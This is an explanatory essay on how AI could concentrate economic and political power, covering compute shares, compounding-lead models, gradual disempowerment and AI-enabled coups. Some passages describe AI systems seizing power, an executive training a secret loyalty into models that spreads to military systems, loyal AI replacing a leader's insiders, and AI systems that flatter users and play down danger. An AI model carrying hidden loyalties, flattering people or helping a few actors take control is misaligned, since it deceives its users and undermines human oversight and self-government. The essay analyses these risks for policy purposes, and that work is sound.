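China has obtained about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, including chips it makes itself, but the true figure is uncertain. The Federal Reserve's study of AI computing (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about the country's data centres is public. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total. Epoch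 AI notes that these estimates also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice the American rule of November 2026 is meant to stop.

China is far behind the United States in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. China has few advanced chips to withhold, so it can't use chip export licences against other countries as Washington does.

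China's companies are stronger in models than in chips, but they earn little from their models. The country's six leading AI firms take in about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. This may be partly because Chinese developers give so much away, including the best open-weight models. These models weaken American companies' power over foreign customers by giving those customers an alternative. Beijing gains little direct power over the same customers, though any who relied on new versions would have to find another supplier if Chinese developers stopped publishing them.

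## Could structural power alone bring lasting dominance?

The United States has more structural power over AI than any other state, but even a very large lead can be temporary. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. Other countries then adopted the new technology, and several overtook Britain.

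The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and describes the administration's policy as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Other countries would become customers without being invaded. To turn such sales into lasting dominance, a leading state or company would have to complete five steps.

| Step | What happens | Evidence it needs |
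|---|---|---|
| Lead | One company or state has much better AI than the rest | The gap keeps growing for years |
| Dependence | Others build their work around the leader's AI | They would lose a lot if supply stopped |
| Loss of alternatives | Other suppliers close or fall too far behind | Customers try to switch and fail |
| Loss of the ability to resist | Workers, voters and governments can no longer make the leader change course | The leader can ignore strikes, laws or sanctions at little cost |
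| Entrenchment | Nobody can undo the arrangement | Defections, new rivals and changes of leadership no longer weaken it |

A leader can get stuck at any step. Nvidia has a lead and dependent customers, for example, but some of those customers are designing their own chips.

### What counts as extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs divide the process into three parts: acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. Under their definition, power concentration is extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A company that became extraordinarily rich by selling AI would have acquired power, but it would not meet the definition if most people could still earn a living, vote and choose another supplier.

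The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains why claims that someone will gain power and claims that others will be disempowered need separate evidence. A basketball coach has power over the players, but does not disempower them if they agree to the training and benefit from it. Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power, and he distinguishes three ways people could lose out: they could fall under illegitimate control, lose the capacity to build a good life, or lose their influence over where civilisation is going. The same distinctions help with AI leaders, since a dominant company might give everyone excellent medical care and still leave them no say in how society develops.

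Stead and Hobbs think concentrated power does harm only when someone uses it to disempower others. Pettit would object to such power as soon as people could no longer resist it, even before anyone used it that way.

### Can a lead grow by itself?

Economies have tended to grow at a roughly constant rate, so a country that was twice as rich as another usually stayed about twice as rich. Forethought argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output, and its growth would speed up as it got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

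Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly growth accelerates. Take k = 0.05 and two countries that do not trade, with outputs of 2 and 1. After five years they produce 4 and 1.33, so the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller. After nine years they produce 20 and 1.82, and it is eleven times the size. (In year ten the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real process.)

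Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could in principle form a trading bloc and outgrow it. But a rise like Britain's would increase the American share to about 70 per cent, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Copying is a bigger obstacle. If an American company's AI taught workers in a German factory to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany, along with much of the knowledge of how to make them. American companies would compete for such sales, and Washington could stop them only by forgoing the income. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying, and is unsure whether any country would.

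A policy of dominance through exports has a problem, because selling AI helps customers learn even as it makes them dependent. The leader can protect its secrets by withholding AI, but this gives other countries a reason to build their own.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, models when a lead in AI fades and when it compounds. In the model, better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that makes the AI better. Meanwhile, rivals copy the leader, which narrows the gaps in both AI quality and use. In one scenario, catching up removes 0.2 of each gap a year, while each gap adds 0.9 of its own size to the other. If both gaps start at 1 and there is enough hardware, each initially grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. The lead compounds even though rivals copy quickly and the AI does not improve itself. In another scenario, catching up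 removes 0.25 of each gap a year and the feedback adds at most 0.1, so the lead fades.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations and found both outcomes possible under a wide range of assumptions. Nobody has measured how strong the feedback would be for AI that can replace all human labour, so Sytsma tried values from zero to one. The share of simulations that end in dominance therefore doesn't estimate how likely dominance is.

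There is fairly good evidence that, for now, rivals can catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading companies' best models. The American lead in chips is much larger and harder to match, so it is more likely to last.

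A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Forethought imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and robots. If these could double their own number every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. But Forethought had estimated elsewhere that doubling would take about a year at first, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. It later decided that faster doubling was more plausible than it had thought. Even then, the company would need governments not to intervene.

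### When customers have nowhere else to go

Customers who dislike the leading developer's terms can switch only if someone still sells an alternative. For example, a rival developer might spend £600 million a year keeping its model up to date and have 1,000 customers who pay £1 million each. If half of them move to the leader's slightly better model, the rival takes in £500 million and can no longer afford the updates. The remaining 500 customers soon have to move too. The customers' choices, though each was sensible, remove the alternative that had kept the leader's prices down.

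The rival's closure would be easier to prevent than to reverse. A government could keep it going with £100 million a year, or large customers could agree to give it some of their work. Once its engineers had left, rebuilding it would cost far more. Customers could keep their copies of open-weight models, but those would become outdated if nobody paid to train new ones.

Customers who depend completely on one supplier can still have some power if the supplier also depends on them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which concerns people's relations with AI systems, argues that one side has leverage only if it controls something the other cannot get elsewhere. By that principle, Taiwan has leverage over the United States because it makes chips that American companies cannot yet replace. A country that offers only customers has much less leverage, since the leader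 has plenty of other customers.

Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without frontier AI could lose nearly all their economic and political leverage, perhaps for good. The essay assumes that American frontier developers will keep most of the gains. If several of these developers compete for foreign customers, or open-weight models stay close behind, countries without their own frontier AI will keep more of the gains and have more room to bargain.

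### When leaders need fewer people

People can resist a leader partly because the leader needs them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that this need has kept institutions serving human interests. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute in each of these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment". Employers and ministries can bring it about just by choosing whatever works best, without any plot by AI systems or their owners.

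Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) compares the effect on governments to the "resource curse", in which a state funded by oil or minerals becomes less accountable because it doesn't rely on its citizens' taxes. If a government raises £80 billion by taxing people's work and £20 billion by taxing AI companies, a strike that halves earnings would cost it 40 per cent of its revenue. If it later raises £10 billion from work and £190 billion from AI, the same strike would cost it 2.5 per cent, as long as the AI keeps running.

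The change could begin while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams do better in the market but follow human values less closely, important work could drift away from what people want, even with a person nominally in charge.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts much of this argument but disputes its conclusion. People would lose their wages, but those who owned companies and other assets would receive the income from AI. Heads of state and of AI companies would remain in charge as long as their systems did what they wanted. These leaders would number perhaps a few dozen, so they could probably agree to stop competing before they lost control themselves. The critique therefore argues that, if AI systems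 are reliable, extreme concentration of power is about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of everyone.

That is an objection to Kulveit and colleagues, but it strengthens the case for dominance by AI leaders, since a small group could end up with nearly all the power without seizing it.

The critique also argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond. People could notice their wages falling and vote for higher taxes on AI or a share in its ownership, while governments still needed their support. This is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. But people would have to organise, and organisational outflanking could prevent that. The critique itself describes a world where most people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger.

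*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been rapid so far, but replacing people in every role would also take many robots and a lot of electricity. People can still resist, as the November votes on data centres showed.

### Where the coup comes in

*AI-Enabled Coups* examines a route to power that uses force or the threat of it. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and they needed soldiers to take part or stand aside. Robots that could fully replace soldiers would remove that need. A head of state might insist that the robots obey him personally. An executive at a leading AI company might train a secret loyalty into its models, which could pass it on to the military systems they helped to design. Or a few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to hack an army's machines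 or design new weapons.

Power gained peacefully can make it easier to seize control by force later. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company grows through ordinary business, automating its own research, raising trillions of dollars and building a huge industrial base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small drones, which attack key officials and take control of the capital.

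The company might not need to build the drones. If ministers knew that it could, they might never try to break it up. An observer would see no violence or explicit threat, but the company would owe its position to the fear of force. Ministers might instead leave the company alone because hospitals and tax offices would stop working without it, in which case its position would rest on structural power. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would have to find out what the ministers feared.

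A coup could also come first and make economic dominance lasting. Forethought notes that people who had taken over a leading state could block the exports that other countries learn from, even if this made their own country poorer.

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent providers and that no one person command enough military systems to stage a coup. Using several providers would also preserve alternatives for everyone else, so it guards against dominance through either structural power or direct coercion.

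### One tool for several kinds of power

A leader could move from structural power to coercion fairly easily, because AI is useful for both. In *The Machinery of Power*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2021) call AI a "general-purpose power technology". They list four ways to influence what someone does: restrict their actions, attach rewards or penalties, give instructions, or persuade them. All four depend on collecting information about people and deciding how to respond, which used to take a large staff. The American government needed seven years to produce tables from its 1880 census, but only two for the more complicated 1890 census, when it used punched-card machines.

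AI can do more of this work than earlier machines could because it can interpret speech, pictures and ordinary writing. It can also identify people, judge their behaviour against a rule and predict how they will react.

Treatment software that detects when a doctor departs from its recommendations could persuade her with evidence for the recommended drug, give her an incentive by cutting her bonus if she refuses it, instruct her to change the prescription, or restrict her by blocking the prescription. The software needs much the same information for all four.

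Leaving a drug off a list is still structural power, distinct from coercion such as threatening the doctor's bonus. But a supplier that already monitors prescriptions could move from one to the other with a software update, whereas a factory owner a century ago would have had to hire more inspectors. If an AI leader treats people gently today, that is therefore weak evidence about what it could do to them later.

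Shevlane and Dafoe leave structural power out of their definition because they are interested in how one actor influences another's behaviour. But their argument implies that if police forces and employers come to rely on AI to monitor and direct people, the supplier of that AI will have structural power over those forces and employers.

They also doubt that spreading AI will necessarily spread power. States and large companies have more data and money, and often the legal authority to punish people. A landlord and a tenant can download the same open-weight model, but only the landlord can use it to decide whom to evict.

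### Would anyone stop it in time?

Governments have good reasons to intervene before a company becomes entrenched, and they can tax it, break it up or nationalise it. The American government's dispute with Anthropic showed how quickly a state can put a leading company's revenue at risk. A leading state is harder to stop because no higher government has authority over it.

In Sytsma's model, followers gain much more from intervening while the gap is small than from a greater effort later. If the lead comes from wide use and reinvested profits, they may be able to delay or prevent dominance, but if it comes from AI that rapidly improves itself, they can do little once the process is under way. A small gap is also the least alarming, and a government would have to pay for its own chips or a second supplier years before it knew whether it needed them.

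The leaders might hold back for fear of being excluded next. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Someone who foresaw this might refuse to join the original 51. The same fear could deter a group of allied countries, though perhaps not if they shared an ideology. It would not deter a single state whose government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

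Permanence is the hardest part to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining their influence, and nobody can observe that in advance. Researchers can, however, check whether leaders can still lose power in the usual ways. Stead and Hobbs observe that rulers have needed generals and officials, and chief executives have needed boards and senior staff, any of whom might turn against them. Leaders also die, and societies change their values. Loyal AI could replace the people a leader depends on and keep pursuing the same goals after the leader's death. A company or state that could do without its own insiders would be much closer to entrenchment than one that only had a large market share.

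### The offense-defense balance returns

A leader on the peaceful route can ignore the offense-defense balance as long as nobody resorts to force, and the arguments for this route assume that nobody will. Forethought set aside whether other countries would intervene militarily, and Sytsma's definition of decisive advantage excludes large outside shocks, such as a war. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest, if the others did not attack it or impose a very strong blockade.

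The balance between attack and defence helps determine whether weaker states could stop the leader. If attack is easy, they can destroy the leader's data centres before it gets too far ahead. If defence is easy, the leader can keep growing behind its defences and may become dominant.

A big enough economic lead can also overcome the defender's advantage. Suppose an attacker has to spend $3 for every $1 that a defender spends. A state with 60 per cent of world output could not conquer the rest if they put everything into defence, because it would need 120 per cent of world output. If it grew peacefully to 90 per cent, it would need only 30 per cent. The threshold is 75 per cent, where the leader has three times the output of everyone else combined.

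Other states can do the same calculation. If they expect to be defenceless in ten years, they have a reason to attack or blockade the leader now, even though it has not attacked anyone. The leader might expect this and strike first. However, military strength is not a fixed ratio of economic output. A country with a tiny share of world output could still deter an invasion with a few nuclear weapons, unless the leader found a way to disable them. But those weapons would not give the country another supplier of AI, and a threat of nuclear war over a cancelled contract might not be believable.

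The balance of force would constrain a leading company much earlier than a leading state, because the company's own government can use force against it while it is still growing. This would not hold if the police and army already depended on systems the company could direct.
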